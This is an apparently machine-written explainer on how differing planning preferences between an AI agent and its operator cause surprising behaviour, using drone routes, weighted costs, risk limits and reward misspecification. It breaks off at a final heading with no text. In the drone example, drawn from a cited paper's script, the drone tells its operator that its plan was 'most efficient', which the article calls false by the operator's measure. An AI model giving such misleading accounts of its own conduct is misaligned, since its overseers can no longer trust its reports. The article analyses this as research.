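# Differences in planning preferences between an agent and its operator as a cause of surprising behaviour

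## What happens when an agent plans by preferences its operator does not know?

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that chooses and carries out a sequence of actions to reach a goal. It may be a robot, a planning program or a language model with access to tools. The operator is the person who gives the agent its goal and is responsible for the result or relies on it. Almost every goal can be reached in several ways, and the agent and operator may rank them differently, for example if one prefers the quickest way and the other the safest. If the operator does not know the agent's ranking, the agent can do exactly what the operator asked and still leave the operator wondering what went wrong. Researchers in automated planning, the branch of the field that studies programs that work out their actions in advance, have studied such mismatches since the mid-2010s, mostly to make an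 agent's behaviour understandable to the people around it.

### The drone and the lake

*Explaining Rebel Behavior in Goal Reasoning Agents* (Dannenhauer, Floyd and colleagues, 2018) describes a delivery drone on a small grid map. The drone starts two cells away from a package, and the dropoff point is on the far side of the map, across a rectangular body of water. The operator, who is elsewhere, tells the drone to deliver the package and return to its initial position.

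In the simplest version, the drone flies straight to the package, straight to the dropoff point and straight home, as the operator expects. If the drone instead treats flight over water as dangerous, without the operator knowing, it still delivers the package but takes a slightly longer route to avoid the water. Because nobody discussed the plan beforehand, the drone cannot know that the operator wanted direct flight. The paper classes this behaviour as rebellion, though unwitting.

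The operator has three questions, either during the flight or at a debriefing afterwards. Was the drone pursuing another goal? No, it pursued only the goal it received. Was its plan the most efficient way to achieve that goal? Yes, it was the most direct route available given the drone's preferences. Why didn't it fly over the water? Flying over the water is too dangerous.

The reply about efficiency is false by the operator's measure, since the map had a shorter route, but the qualifier about preferences makes it true by the drone's. The drone had no second goal, and an engineer who searched its software for a fault would find none, because the planner returned the best plan by the measure it had. The exchange is a script written to motivate research, and a real planner would need extra components to produce such answers. It still isolates the effect of differing preferences, because the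 operator is puzzled even though both sides have the same goal and the drone executes its plan correctly.

### What makes one plan better than another

In planning research, a goal is a condition on how things should end up, such as the package being at the dropoff point and the drone being back where it started. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati, 2024) gives the usual formal definition of a planning problem, which consists of facts that can be true or false, actions, a starting state, a goal and a cost for each action. Every action has preconditions, which must hold before the agent can take it, and effects, which make some facts true and others false. A plan is a sequence of actions, and it is valid if carrying it out from the starting state leads to a state that satisfies the goal. The cost of a plan π is the sum of the costs of its actions, C(π)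 = C(a₁) + … + C(aₖ). A valid plan is optimal if no other valid plan costs less.

The goal in this scheme usually fixes only a few facts, and whether the drone crossed water on the way is not one of them. That depends on the planning preference, which ranks the plans that reach the goal, and on the plan-quality criterion, the measure someone uses to compare plans, such as duration, risk, cost or a weighted mix of these. As an invented example, suppose the direct flight takes 10 minutes, 4 of them over water, and the detour takes 12 minutes, none over water. An operator who compares plans only by duration prefers the direct flight, but a drone that adds one penalty minute for each minute over water scores the direct flight at 14 and the detour at 12, so it takes the detour.

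Planning languages can specify a goal separately from the criterion for judging plans that reach it. Version 2.1 of PDDL, the standard notation for planning problems, added an optional field called the metric, which specifies how to evaluate a plan. As Fox and Long (2003) explain in *PDDL2.1*, the same start and goal can yield entirely different optimal plans when the metric changes. A test in *Taming Numbers and Durations in the Model Checking Integrated Planning System* (2011) shows this on an air travel task, with the same passengers and destinations in both runs. With fuel as the only criterion, the planner reduced speed and burned 333.33 units per flight. When total time was weighted ten times as heavily as fuel, it included some fast flights.

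Some conditions, called hard constraints, cannot be traded in this way because every acceptable plan must meet them. A soft preference makes a plan better, but the agent can give it up for something else. *Preferences and Soft Constraints in PDDL3* (Gerevini and Long, 2006) built this distinction into the language by letting the user set a penalty for each violation of a soft preference. For instance, a user can specify that using every aeroplane matters more than saving 100 units of fuel. Hard constraints in this scheme can be legal rules or operating procedures as well as physical limits.

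The drone's avoidance of water is a soft preference, since in another variant of the story it crosses the lake when it runs low on fuel. An operator who heard only that flying over the water is "too dangerous" could easily mistake the preference for a hard constraint, and would then wrongly expect the drone never to cross the lake.

All of this assumes that actions have certain outcomes. When they don't, researchers commonly describe the task as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and the chosen action, and a reward for each step. ("Markov" means that those probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there.) If the wind sometimes pushes the drone into a neighbouring cell, a fixed list of moves is of little use, so the plan becomes a rule that assigns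 an action to every state, and the best plan is the one with the highest expected total reward. The rewards now represent both the drone's goal, as a large reward for delivery, and its preference, say as −1 for each minute of flight and a further −1 for each minute over water. This is mathematically convenient, but it makes the agent's goal harder to distinguish from its preferences about how to achieve it.

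### Where the two sides diverge

The expected plan is the plan the operator thinks the agent will follow. It comes from the operator's model of the agent, which consists of their beliefs about its goals, abilities, information and preferences. Even professionals can have patchy models. In *Understanding Pilots' Explanations of Automation Surprises*, Mauro, Loukopoulou and Trippe asked 202 airline pilots to explain five events in which aircraft automation behaved unexpectedly. Depending on the event, 19% to 86% of the answers were complete and correct.

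Dannenhauer and colleagues name three things that may differ between agent and operator and so create a need for explanation:

- planning preferences, such as avoiding water;
- methods of judging plan quality, such as duration against safety;
- observable information, since the agent is on the spot and the operator is not.

An agent and its operator have a preference gap when they have different preferences or judge quality differently, and a knowledge gap when they have different beliefs about the world or the agent's abilities.

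Preferences and quality criteria overlap more than the list suggests. A drone with no rule about water that scored plans by the chance of losing the package might fly the same detour. The difference still matters to the operator, because a standing preference about water affects flights near water, whereas a drone that scores plans by risk will also behave unexpectedly around power lines, crowds and bad weather.

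Differences in information can produce behaviour that looks just like the result of different preferences. In *Explanation to Avert Surprise*, Gervasio, Myers and colleagues (2018) describe watching autonomous agents they had developed suddenly turn away from their destinations. Their first thought was almost always that something had broken, but on inspection the agent had a good reason, such as an unexpected event or a more urgent task. If developers misread their own agents this way, an operator who sees only a track on a map has little chance of identifying the cause.

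### Needless caution and apparent recklessness

An unstated preference is one that either the agent or the operator holds but has not communicated to the other.

When an agent holds a preference that its operator does not know about, the operator usually sees the agent as needlessly cautious. The drone at the lake is one example. Another is a hired car whose navigation system still has "avoid tolls" switched on from the previous customer. The new driver asks for the airport and is sent along side streets for forty minutes. The system is planning correctly, but by a preference that the driver never set and does not know about.

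When the operator has a preference that the agent lacks, the agent looks reckless. Chakraborti, Kulkarni and colleagues (2018), in *Explicability?*, mention a household planner that decides not to vacuum while elderly residents are asleep. Without that consideration, the robot may well start at three in the morning because the floor is clear. They find it hard to say whether the sleeper's complaint would reflect a preference ("I don't want vacuuming while I am asleep") or an expectation that no one would design a robot to vacuum at odd hours. This ambiguity helps explain why such preferences stay unstated, since people seldom think to request what they assume any sensible machine already does.

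A missing preference is probably harder to deal with than an extra one. The drone can report that it avoids water if someone asks about its detour, but the vacuum cleaner has no such reason to report, because its plan took no account of sleep. The planner's model may also lack the relevant quantities, not just a weight on them. Fox and Long note that a PDDL metric can refer only to quantities that the problem description tracks, so a planner cannot minimise distance if no action updates a distance counter. Similarly, a planner whose model contains no noise and no sleepers cannot prefer quiet plans, however the operator sets the weights. Excess caution mostly causes delay, which can be serious if the package holds medicine, while a plan that ignores a safeguard may do its harm before anyone checks it.

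An operator still cannot reliably tell from how an action looks who holds the unstated preference. An agent with a hidden preference for speed would look reckless, but so can a cautious agent. In one of the sample explanations that Gervasio and colleagues write for an agent, it enters a no-fly zone to avoid dangerously high winds. An operator who sees only the zone's boundary on the map would mistake this caution for recklessness.

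### Surprise and harm

In planning, surprise is a mismatch between the agent's actual plan and the expected plan. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (2018) defines a formal version based on cost: an agent's behaviour is inexplicable to a human if the plan that is best in the agent's own model costs more, in the human's model of the agent, than the best plan in that model. In the drone example, with the same invented figures, the detour costs 12 in the operator's model and the direct flight costs 10, so the detour is a surprise. This test is narrower than the everyday notion of surprise. If the two best routes are equally long, neither counts as inexplicable, but an operator who had only one of them in mind may still be startled by the other. This is why Gervasio and colleagues include equally good alternatives in their list of triggers for surprise.

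A plan can be surprising under this definition and still be a good one. Sreedharan and colleagues observe that people can be surprised when a toddler makes an optimal chess move, because the move does not fit their model of toddlers. Surprise reliably prompts questions. *Finding Uncommon Ground* (2025) argues that non-expert users generally trust something like a household robot, and that when they ask for an explanation, the likely reason is that it did something they had not expected.

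Surprise does not always lead to harm. De Boer and Hurts (2017), in *Automation surprise*, surveyed 200 Dutch airline pilots and estimated that each has about three automation surprises a year, when the pilot asks what the aircraft is doing now. One pilot said that if you program a new approach while already on the approach, the aircraft can turn back towards the start of the procedure. De Boer and Dekker (2017), in *Models of Automation Surprise*, analysed the same survey and reported that 90% of the surprises led to no undesired aircraft state and only one involved damage to the aircraft. These figures rely on pilots' recollections, and possibly only a few of the surprises came from anything like a preference gap, since pilots blamed a system malfunction in 63% of cases. The rate of harm was also low partly because trained people were at the controls, which is not true of a delivery drone.

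Surprising behaviour may do harm even when nothing breaks. Gervasio and colleagues worry that sound behaviour which looks faulty will erode trust, and people who lose trust in a system may stop using it. But of the 180 pilots who reported a surprise, 106 said that their trust in the automation had not changed, and only 17 reported a reduction in the upper half of the scale. A new operator with a new drone might lose more trust.

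An agent can also cause harm without surprising its operator, because the plan the operator expects can itself be bad. *Explicablility as Minimizing Distance from Expected Behavior* (2016) warns that a person's mental model may imply plans that are prohibitively resource-intensive for the robot, or that it cannot carry out at all. If the drone is right about the water, it may end up in the lake by flying straight across as its operator expected.

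A preference gap can also exist for a long time without causing surprise. If every delivery so far has stayed on one shore, the direct route avoids the water anyway, so the operator and the drone rank the same plan first. The operator would learn almost nothing from a hundred such flights about what the drone will do when an address is on the other side. Chakraborti and colleagues note that the same holds even for goals, since an agent can behave just as the observer expects, and achieve the goal the observer has in mind, while its real goal is something else.

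## How does a difference in preferences change the plan?

The most common way to give a planner preferences is to have it multiply each quantity that matters by a weight, add the results and return the plan with the lowest total. *Tradeoff-Focused Contrastive Explanation for MDP Planning* (Sukkerd, Simmons and Garlan, 2020) uses this method for a mobile robot, combining travel time, expected collisions and intrusiveness, and explains the robot's route by contrasting it with alternatives. Intrusiveness has no natural unit, unlike time and collisions, so the designer must make up a penalty for driving through a private area, and the people who work there might well have picked a different number.

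### The weight at which the plan switches

The lake shows what a difference in one weight does. (All the lake figures in this section are invented.) The direct route now takes 20 minutes, 6 of them over water, and the detour takes 26 minutes, none over water. The drone minimises

cost = total minutes + w × minutes over water,

so w is the number of extra minutes the drone would fly to avoid one minute over water. The direct route costs 20 + 6w, and the detour costs 26 whatever w is. They tie at w = 1, and above that the drone takes the detour. For any two routes like these, the switch comes at the extra minutes the detour takes divided by the minutes over water it avoids, here 6/6.

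The route stays the same as w rises from 0 to 1, then changes completely once w passes 1. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) describes the general pattern. Each plan's weighted value is a straight line when plotted against the weight, and the best plan changes only where two lines cross. The size of a difference in preferences therefore doesn't reliably predict the size of the surprise. For example, drones with weights of 0.99 and 1.01 fly different routes, while drones with weights of 1.1 and 50 fly the same one.

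Suppose the operator does not care about water (w = 0) and the drone's weight is 0.9. Both rank the direct route first. The next delivery crosses a wider part of the lake, where the direct route still takes 20 minutes but spends 12 of them over water. The threshold falls to 6/12 = 0.5, which is between the two weights, so only the operator still ranks the direct route first.

| Weight on water | Direct, narrow part | Direct, wide part | Detour |
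|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (operator) | 20 | 20 | 26 |
| 0.9 (drone) | 25.4 | 30.8 | 26 |

On the second delivery, the drone flies around the lake. It is using the same preference weight as always, but the operator has seen it cross this lake before and might naturally suspect a fault.

### What past agreement establishes

Even if the drone crossed the narrow part many times, that would show only that its w is no more than 1. An agent and its operator can agree on past tasks and still have different preferences, because each task shows only which side of its threshold their preferences fall on.

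*Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) gives a mathematical model of an agent that has to learn a person's preferences by watching them. Watching one task is never enough, because infinitely many reward functions would make the same behaviour optimal. In the model, the person's reward has two parts. One is specific to the task, such as a reward for completing a parallel park. The other stays the same across tasks and covers things like courtesy to other drivers. The agent cannot see this second part, so it could park neatly but box in the neighbouring cars. Whenever the agent proposes a plan that is clearly worse by the person's standard, the person is surprised and demonstrates the right one.

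How fast the agent learns depends on who picks the tasks. If the agent picks them, it can find the hidden reward by binary search. In the drone's case, a flight with a threshold of 0.5 would show whether the operator's w is above or below 0.5, the next flight would halve the remaining range, and ten well-chosen lakes would locate a weight between 0 and 1 to within about a thousandth. For tasks that arrive in arbitrary order, as real deliveries do, Amin and colleagues prove an upper limit on the total number of surprises, but not when they will come. The limit grows roughly with the square of the number of features the reward depends on. If similar tasks repeat, the agent learns little from them and mostly behaves well, but it is likely to err when an unfamiliar task turns up.

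Testing by the designer has the same weakness. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) points out that designers check that an objective works in the scenarios they have in mind, but the agent later meets others, such as new types of terrain. An engineer who tested the drone only on narrow lakes could set w anywhere from 0 to 1 and see no difference.

### A route that no weight selects

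So far the operator could remove the gap by finding the right value of w. A third possible route cuts across a corner of the lake and takes 24 minutes, 3 of them over water. This route is Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other route beats it on one criterion without being worse on the other. The direct route is quicker but spends more time over water, and the detour spends less time over water but is slower.

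The corner route costs 24 + 3w. It beats the direct route only if 24 + 3w < 20 + 6w, which requires w > 4/3, and it beats the detour only if 24 + 3w < 26, which requires w < 2/3. No value of w meets both conditions, so as the operator raises w from zero, the drone switches from the direct route to the detour at w = 1 and never takes the intermediate corner route.

No weighted sum of flight time and time over water would select the corner route. The average of the direct route and the detour is 23 minutes of flight with 3 over water, and the corner route takes 24 minutes with the same time over water. Whatever the weights, either the direct route or the detour scores at least as well as that average, and therefore better than the corner route.

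Such dents are common in route planning. Wilde, Smith and Alonso-Mora (2023), in *Scalarizing Multi-Objective Robot Planning Problems using Weighted Maximization*, planned paths around two obstacles, trading path length against closeness to the obstacles. The weighted sum produced many paths between the obstacles but only a few around them, and no choice of weights would have produced the missing compromises. They trace the problem to there being separate ways round, as there are with a lake. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* gives an example that doesn't involve routes. A mine owner would like to dig at a site with two minerals, to serve clients with different interests, but the site holds less of each mineral than the single-mineral sites do, and at any set of prices one of those sites is worth more.

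A planner that may randomise can avoid this problem. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) reports that weighted sums reach every Pareto-optimal plan when random choices are allowed, but can miss some when plans must be deterministic. For the lake, tossing a coin to choose between the direct route and the detour averages 23 minutes with 3 over water, which is better than the corner route. This doesn't help an operator who wants no more than 3 minutes over water on each flight, because half the flights would spend 6. In some settings randomising is worse than unhelpful. The survey gives the example of tossing a coin to choose a patient's treatment.

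The corner route is the best one for an operator who wants the quickest route with at most 3 minutes over water. Adjusting the weight will not make a drone that minimises a weighted sum choose that route. The operator's and the drone's criteria differ in form, so one of them has to change the formula.

Wilde and colleagues propose scoring each plan by its largest weighted cost instead of the sum. With a weight of 1 on total minutes and 5 on minutes over water, the direct route scores 30 for its minutes over water, while the corner route scores 24 and the detour 26, both for total minutes, so the corner route wins. For every Pareto-optimal plan, some set of weights makes this rule select it. However, finding the best path on a graph becomes NP-hard, so in practice the computing time can grow very rapidly with the size of the map. Razzaq, Theurkauf and colleagues (2026) object in *Multi-Objective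 Kinodynamic Motion Planning with Asymptotic Pareto Optimality* that it is also hard to tell in advance which weights give which compromise.

### Limits and strict priorities

Razzaq and colleagues work on three alternatives to a single score. The planner can minimise one cost while keeping the others within limits, which is what the operator with the 3-minute limit wants. It can also minimise costs in strict order of priority, or find all the Pareto-optimal plans and let someone else choose.

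Under a strict priority, the second criterion only breaks ties on the first. *Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Path Finding with Lexicographic Cost Preferences* (2025) gives the example of putting safety before energy when robots interact with people. As *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) explains, the smallest gain on the first criterion outweighs any loss on the second, which can lead to odd flights. A drone that puts dryness first and speed second takes the 26-minute detour, and so does a drone with w = 1.1, so the operator can't tell them apart by their routes. If a closure along the shore lengthens the detour to 60 minutes, the first drone still takes it, while the second crosses the lake at a cost of 26.6.

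With a short list of routes, a large enough weight will always give the same order as a strict priority. Razzaq and colleagues prove that when costs vary continuously, no single score of any kind can reproduce that order. Two routes would also almost never tie exactly, so the second criterion would almost never count. To fix this, they treat costs within a set tolerance as equal. If the drone treats routes within 3 minutes of the driest as equally dry, the corner route ties with the detour on water and is chosen because it is faster.

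The third approach suits cases in which the parties have not agreed on a formula. *Evolutionary Biparty Multiobjective UAV Path Planning* (2026) models drone routing with two decision-makers, one responsible for efficiency and the other, a regulator, for safety. The efficiency side has four objectives: path length, changes of altitude, energy use and distance from the points where the drone must hover. Because each party's objectives are kept separate, neither has to state its concerns as a weight in the other's formula.

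### Preferences about what happens on the way

Avoiding water is a preference about the journey. Wright, Mattmüller and Nebel (2018) distinguish soft goals, which are optional conditions on the final state, from soft trajectory constraints, which are optional conditions on the states along the way. PDDL3, a planning language in which users can attach penalties to violated preferences, has operators for trajectory constraints. Gerevini and Long define operators to specify that a condition holds always, at some time, at most once, within a deadline, or before or after another condition, so a user can write "always stay off the water" in one line.

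That line sets a flat penalty rather than a penalty per minute, because PDDL3 registers only whether a plan violates a preference, not by how much. If the penalty equals p minutes, the direct route counts as 20 + p minutes whether it spends 6 or 12 of them over water, so the drone switches to the detour at p = 6 on both parts of the lake. It never takes the corner route, which is slower than the direct route and also breaks the rule. A drone with a flat penalty of 5 and a drone with w = 0.9 both cross the narrow part, but only the first crosses the wide part.

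Small differences in how the user writes a preference can also change the plan. In one of Gerevini and Long's examples, tourists are supposed to visit Paris. A single preference that all of them visit adds one penalty if anyone misses out, while a separate preference for each tourist adds a penalty for each person who misses out. "I'd like the tourists to see Paris" could mean either. But under the first version, once one tourist cannot go, sending the rest does not reduce the penalty, so the planner may leave them out too.

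In *Planning with Qualitative Temporal Preferences*, Bienvenu, Fritz and McIlraith (2006) consider it hard to get numerical penalties from people. Their language lets the user rank alternatives written as formulas in temporal logic, which has terms such as "always", "eventually" and "until". The user also marks how far apart the alternatives are, using either numbers or words from "best" to "worst". Preferences can be conditional, so the drone could prefer to stay off the water only if it starts with a full battery.

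Their running example is Claire, who wants to be at home and no longer hungry. On food, she gives pizza 0, spaghetti 0.4 and crêpes 0.5, where lower is better. On waiting, she gives takeaway 0, cooking with what she has 0.2, a restaurant 0.7, and cooking after a trip to the grocery store 0.9. Crêpes made from what is in the house therefore score 0.5 and 0.2. Suppose the only alternative is pizza at a restaurant, which scores 0 and 0.7. The language offers several ways to combine the two:

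- If the worse score counts, Claire eats crêpes, by 0.5 to 0.7.
- If food has strict priority, she goes out for pizza.
- If the scores are added, the plans tie at 0.7.

An agent could thus know both of Claire's rankings exactly and still plan the wrong dinner, because it combined them differently than she would. Bienvenu and colleagues report that people who reviewed or used the language found these combinations useful, but had not tested this in a usability study.

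### Duration against safety

The same arithmetic applies when the drone has no rule about water, only a preference for arriving intact. Suppose each minute over water carries a 0.1% chance of losing the drone, so the direct route carries a risk of 1 − 0.999⁶, or about 0.6%. If losing the drone is as bad as L minutes of delay, the direct route is equivalent to an expected 20 + 0.006L minutes, approximately, and the detour is better only if L is above about 1,000 minutes, or nearly 17 hours. In the earlier formula, w is 0.001 × L.

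Stating the preference this way gives the two sides a specific number to disagree about. An operator who judges plans by duration alone has in effect set L to zero, and would probably revise that figure if asked what the drone cost. The two sides could more reasonably disagree about whether L should be above 1,000, and the answer may differ between a cheap drone carrying socks and an expensive one carrying a transplant organ.

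Many engineers would rather not set L. *Solving Mission-Wide Chance-Constrained Optimal Control Using Dynamic Programming* (2022) notes that it is hard to decide how large a penalty for risk should be, since a high one can make the plan too conservative and a low one can make it too dangerous. The usual alternative is a direct limit on the probability of failure. A limit of 0.4% per flight rules out the direct route but allows the corner route, which has a failure probability of about 0.3% and is the quickest route left. The planner would not have selected the corner route at any value of L, for the same reason that it did not at any value of w.

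*Vulcan* (2018), a paper on planning within risk limits, has a worked example of this problem. The agent chooses one of three actions, and the second is the best one within the limit. If the designer replaces the limit with a penalty of M for failure, the agent picks the third action, which is too risky, whenever M is below 125, and the first whenever M is above 125. At exactly 125, the first and third actions tie, and both still score better than the second. Raising the penalty step by step until the plan becomes safe enough would therefore skip the second action and end at the first.

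A limit also needs a scope, which people can easily leave out. A drone that accepts up to 0.1% risk in each minute could cross a lake of any width without breaking that limit. Sixty minutes over water would carry a total risk of nearly 6%, far more than an operator who meant 0.1% for the whole mission would accept. A limit may also apply only to an average. *Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk* (2014) points out that the standard constrained version of a Markov decision process limits only expected costs, which does not guarantee a limit on the probability of failure. The coin-tossing drone would satisfy a limit of 3 minutes over water on average while spending 6 minutes there on about half its flights.

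### When the battery runs short

A hard constraint and a strong soft preference can produce the same route for a long time. When both the direct route and the detour are available, a drone that must never fly over water takes the detour, and so does a drone with any w above 1.

Now suppose the battery allows only 24 minutes of flight, which rules out the detour and leaves only the direct route. The drone with the soft preference takes that route however large w is, because the penalty for flying over water can't change the choice when there is no alternative. The drone with the hard constraint has no valid plan and stays on the ground. Mistaking a rule for a preference can therefore also cause surprise, because the operator will expect a delivery and wonder why the package has not moved.

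If the corner route is available too, the battery has exactly enough charge for it. The drone with the soft preference then compares 20 + 6w with 24 + 3w, and takes the corner route when w is above 4/3. It would not have chosen that route at any weight while the competing route was still available. The operator might reasonably think the drone's preference had changed, although it is the same as before.

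A battery limit can be a preference rather than a physical limit. *Using Generic Preferences to Incrementally Improve Plan Quality* (Rabideau, Engelhardt and Chien, 2000) describes a planner built at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) and uses a robot's battery to explain why the planner needs soft preferences. Draining the battery completely may be physically possible, but keeping some charge is less risky and better for battery life. If the designer writes the preferred level as a hard constraint, the planner can't produce any plan that requires a full drain. The JPL planner instead gives the charge a score between 0 and 1 and a weight, and the designer can set a ceiling, such as 90%, above which extra charge doesn't raise the score. If the drone's 24 minutes include a reserve, an operator with an urgent package might prefer to use the reserve and fly around the lake, but a planner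 that treats the reserve as fixed will never offer that option.

### Speed-oriented and safety-first profiles in a simulated care robot

*Mission-Aligned Learning-Informed Control of Autonomous Systems* (Kungurtsev, Di Frenna and colleagues, 2026; first posted in 2025) reports an experiment in which only the weights differed between groups of runs. A simulated robot works in a care centre with two pharmacies, two supply rooms, a kitchen and a patient's bed that it can approach from either side. In one task it fetches and delivers a medicine and a supplement, and in the other it prepares a sandwich, a salad or a hot meal. Every leg between two locations has a congestion risk, the chance of meeting obstacles or staff.

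The planner gives each step a penalty, which is a weighted sum of five features: time, safety, battery use, proximity to the patient and manner of approach. Each of the experiment's five patient profiles has its own true weights. The speed-oriented profile puts 0.50 on time and 0.12 on safety, and the safety-first profile puts 0.10 on time and 0.50 on safety. In the lake example, risk would count about a quarter as much as time for the first profile and five times as much for the second, although the features are scaled, so these ratios do not convert into minutes. The robot starts without knowing the weights and adjusts its estimates after each episode using the patient's ratings, which a formula generates from the true weights plus some noise. Each profile had five runs of 40 episodes, alternating between the two tasks.

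The robot completed its task in every episode, so the runs differed only in how it did so. For medicine deliveries, when the robot prioritised speed, it tended to use the combination of pharmacy and supply room with the shortest travel time, even if the route went through riskier corridors. When it prioritised safety, it tended to take longer, less congested routes. It then also favoured the right side of the bed, even when the patient preferred the left, because the simulation makes the left side riskier.

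Kungurtsev and colleagues define a plan variant by the planner's larger decisions, such as which pharmacy it visits, the order of its stops, which meal it prepares and which side of the bed it approaches. Their summary table lists three variants each for the speed-oriented, safety-first and energy-conscious profiles, but the text gives four for each of the first two and five for the third. Some of the variety within a profile probably comes from the robot changing its estimates as it learns. The description of the routes is more useful than these counts, although it covers only tendencies and not how often each route occurred.

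The result also follows partly from the layout, since the designers made shorter routes through the centre generally riskier. The experiment confirms that changing the weights is enough to change the route when the surroundings contain a trade-off. It had no human operator, so it did not test whether anyone would find the routes surprising.

This planner treats battery use as both a rule and a preference. The robot may not make a move that would leave too little charge to reach the nearest charger, and the planner adds a penalty when the charge runs low. The energy-conscious profile gives battery use a weight of 0.45 and time only 0.15, but in medicine deliveries it took routes close to those of the speed-oriented profile, because a shorter path saves both time and charge. Staff who had watched only those deliveries could easily have thought the robot was prioritising speed. Its preference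 was easier to see with meals, where it ruled out a hot meal, which uses much more energy than a sandwich or a salad.

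## Where do the differences in preferences come from?

In the lake examples, the operator and the drone each had a ranking of plans before the flight began, but real operators often don't have one. *Planning as an Iterative Process* (Smith, 2012) describes how NASA planned the work of the Mars Exploration Rovers. During the first year, geologists, atmospheric scientists, biologists and engineers met every Martian night to choose a rover's activities for the next day. They wanted more than the rover's time, energy and data storage allowed, and their requests conflicted. For instance, a photograph needs good light, while the infrared spectrometer needs to be cold and dark.

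According to Smith, the scientists couldn't have listed their goals and preferences when the meeting started, because they did not yet know what was achievable, how much each goal was worth, or what they preferred. They worked this out by proposing and examining options, and only then passed their goals to a specialist who built the detailed plan. In the textbook version of planning, they would have given a planner the full list at the start, and it would have returned the best plan.

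Smith thinks that asking the scientists directly about their preferences would have been slow and annoying, partly because they may not have been aware of some of them. The scientists rarely said that one whole plan was better than another. They picked out parts to keep or change, and their preferences shifted with the state of the rover and with what they had just discovered. This is an insider's account without measurements, since Smith worked at NASA and was arguing for planners that people could use while still making up their minds. But these scientists were experts who planned for the same rover every day. Someone who sends out a drone twice a month probably has less settled preferences, and may not know that they mind a detour until they see one.

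### What an operator doesn't think to mention

Even operators who know what they want leave things out. Some things seem too obvious to mention, like not vacuuming at three in the morning. Operators also wouldn't forbid something they were sure couldn't happen, and *Expectation Alignment* (Mechergui and Sreedharan, 2024) gives the example of a robot jumping onto a table. They may also omit a step they think is bound to happen anyway. *Inferring Implicit Goals Across Differing Task Models* (2025) deals with missing subgoals that arise when the user and the agent understand a task differently.

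In the table example, the operator is wrong about the robot's abilities, which is a knowledge gap. It becomes a preference gap once the operator has written the instructions, because they give the robot no reason to prefer plans that stay off the table.

Mechergui and Sreedharan formalise such cases by treating a reward as a means to an end. The operator wants a particular outcome and writes a reward that they believe will make the agent produce it. The account uses two models of the task, each a Markov decision process without the reward. The agent plans with Dᴿ, and Dᴴ contains what the operator believes about the agent and its surroundings. The two models share their states and starting point, but they may differ in which actions are available and where those actions lead.

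The operator's wishes form an expectation set. Each expectation constrains how often the agent visits certain states, with later visits counting for less. It consists of a set of states, a relation such as "equals" or "is greater than", and a number between 0 and 1. For the drone, "never fly over the bird reserve" would be (reserve cells, =, 0), and "reach the dropoff point" would be (dropoff cell, >, 0). Mechergui and Sreedharan don't assume that people have such triples in their heads. They explain that an operator would write a reward instead of listing the expectations because the code can be far shorter than the list.

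Two definitions follow:

- A reward is *human-sufficient* if every plan that the operator thinks the agent might choose satisfies every expectation in Dᴴ.
- A human-sufficient reward is *misspecified* if at least one plan that is optimal for it in Dᴿ breaks at least one expectation there.

An operator can check a reward carefully and find nothing wrong with it, because the fault appears only in a model they don't have.

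### Two switches

The paper's main example is an agent that can press one of two switches. One leads to a safe end state and the other to an unsafe one, and the agent stops acting in both. The operator wants the safe state but believes that the left switch leads to it, when the right one does.

Since the agent does nothing after pressing a switch, only the rewards for pressing left and pressing right matter. Any reward that the operator accepts must make left at least as good as right. Pressing left is then an optimal plan for the agent, and it leads to the unsafe state. A higher reward for pressing right would bring the agent to safety, but the operator would reject it as a mistake.

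Mechergui and Sreedharan conclude that for some tasks, every human-sufficient reward is misspecified. They object to inverse reward design, which treats the stated reward as evidence of the operator's one true reward, because it makes no sense to look for a true reward in such tasks. The operator's expectations do carry over to the agent's model, since "reach the safe state and avoid the unsafe one" means the same in both models. The agent should therefore look for a plan that satisfies the expectations in its own model, or recognise that there isn't one.

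The theorem shows that such tasks exist but not that they are common, and the example works only because the rewards are for actions. If the operator could give ten points for ending up in the safe state, the agent would press the right-hand switch. The operator would see it press the "wrong" switch but still get the result they wanted. So an operator who is unsure how an agent works would do better to reward results than steps, where the task allows it.

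### Working back from the reward

The paper also gives an algorithm for recovering the expectations from the reward. It applies when the operator wants the agent to visit some states and never enter others, but the agent doesn't know which states these are. The agent knows the reward and Dᴴ, and assumes the operator expected an optimal plan.

If that is right, every plan that is optimal in the operator's model must avoid all forbidden states and visit every goal state, since otherwise the operator would have rejected the reward. The agent can therefore list the states that no optimal plan visits as possibly forbidden, and the states that every optimal plan visits as possible goals. It checks each state by solving linear programs, a standard kind of optimisation problem. Both lists will include extra states, but they won't miss any that the operator cares about.

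Mechergui and Sreedharan advise against treating states with high rewards as goals and those with low rewards as forbidden, because people also use rewards to hint at how to do a task, and give no reward or penalty to states they consider certain or impossible.

Next, the agent uses its own model to look for a plan that visits every possible goal and no possibly forbidden state. If there is one, it follows that plan without asking the operator anything. Otherwise, it finds the plan that departs least from the lists and asks the operator whether it must avoid the possibly forbidden states that the plan visits, and whether it must visit the possible goals that the plan misses. If the operator says yes about a state, the agent adds a hard constraint, and if the operator says no, it removes the state from its list. The agent repeats this until it finds a plan, shows that none exists or has no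 states left to ask about.

In the reverse of the running example, the operator believes that the drone cannot fly over water. Every good route in the operator's model follows the shore, so the whole lake goes on the list of possibly forbidden states. The drone takes the shore route without asking about the lake, although the operator might have been delighted with a shortcut. It would ask only if the shore were closed. The calculation of the final plan also leaves out the operator's reward, so it searches for a plan that breaks no expectations rather than a fast one.

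Mechergui and Sreedharan tested the method on five kinds of grid world, including mazes, rooms joined by doors and a map with a moving walkway that the operator doesn't know about. They created the operator's model by slightly altering the real one. Depending on the world and its size, the method required between 1.4 and 14.25 questions on average, with the most on an 11-by-11 grid, and took between 3 seconds and just under 4 minutes.

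They compared it with two existing methods. Minimax-regret querying, which asks the user about possible side effects, solved none of the problems within the 30-minute limit. A simplified version of inverse reward design took less than a second, but its plans broke between 0.9 and 6 expectations on average. The new method is guaranteed to break none if its assumptions hold. The tests met those assumptions by design, because the agent had the operator's exact model and a program answered its questions correctly. The only other method that finished could not ask questions, so the results are stronger evidence that asking helps than that the new method chooses its questions well.

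### Do operators expect optimal plans?

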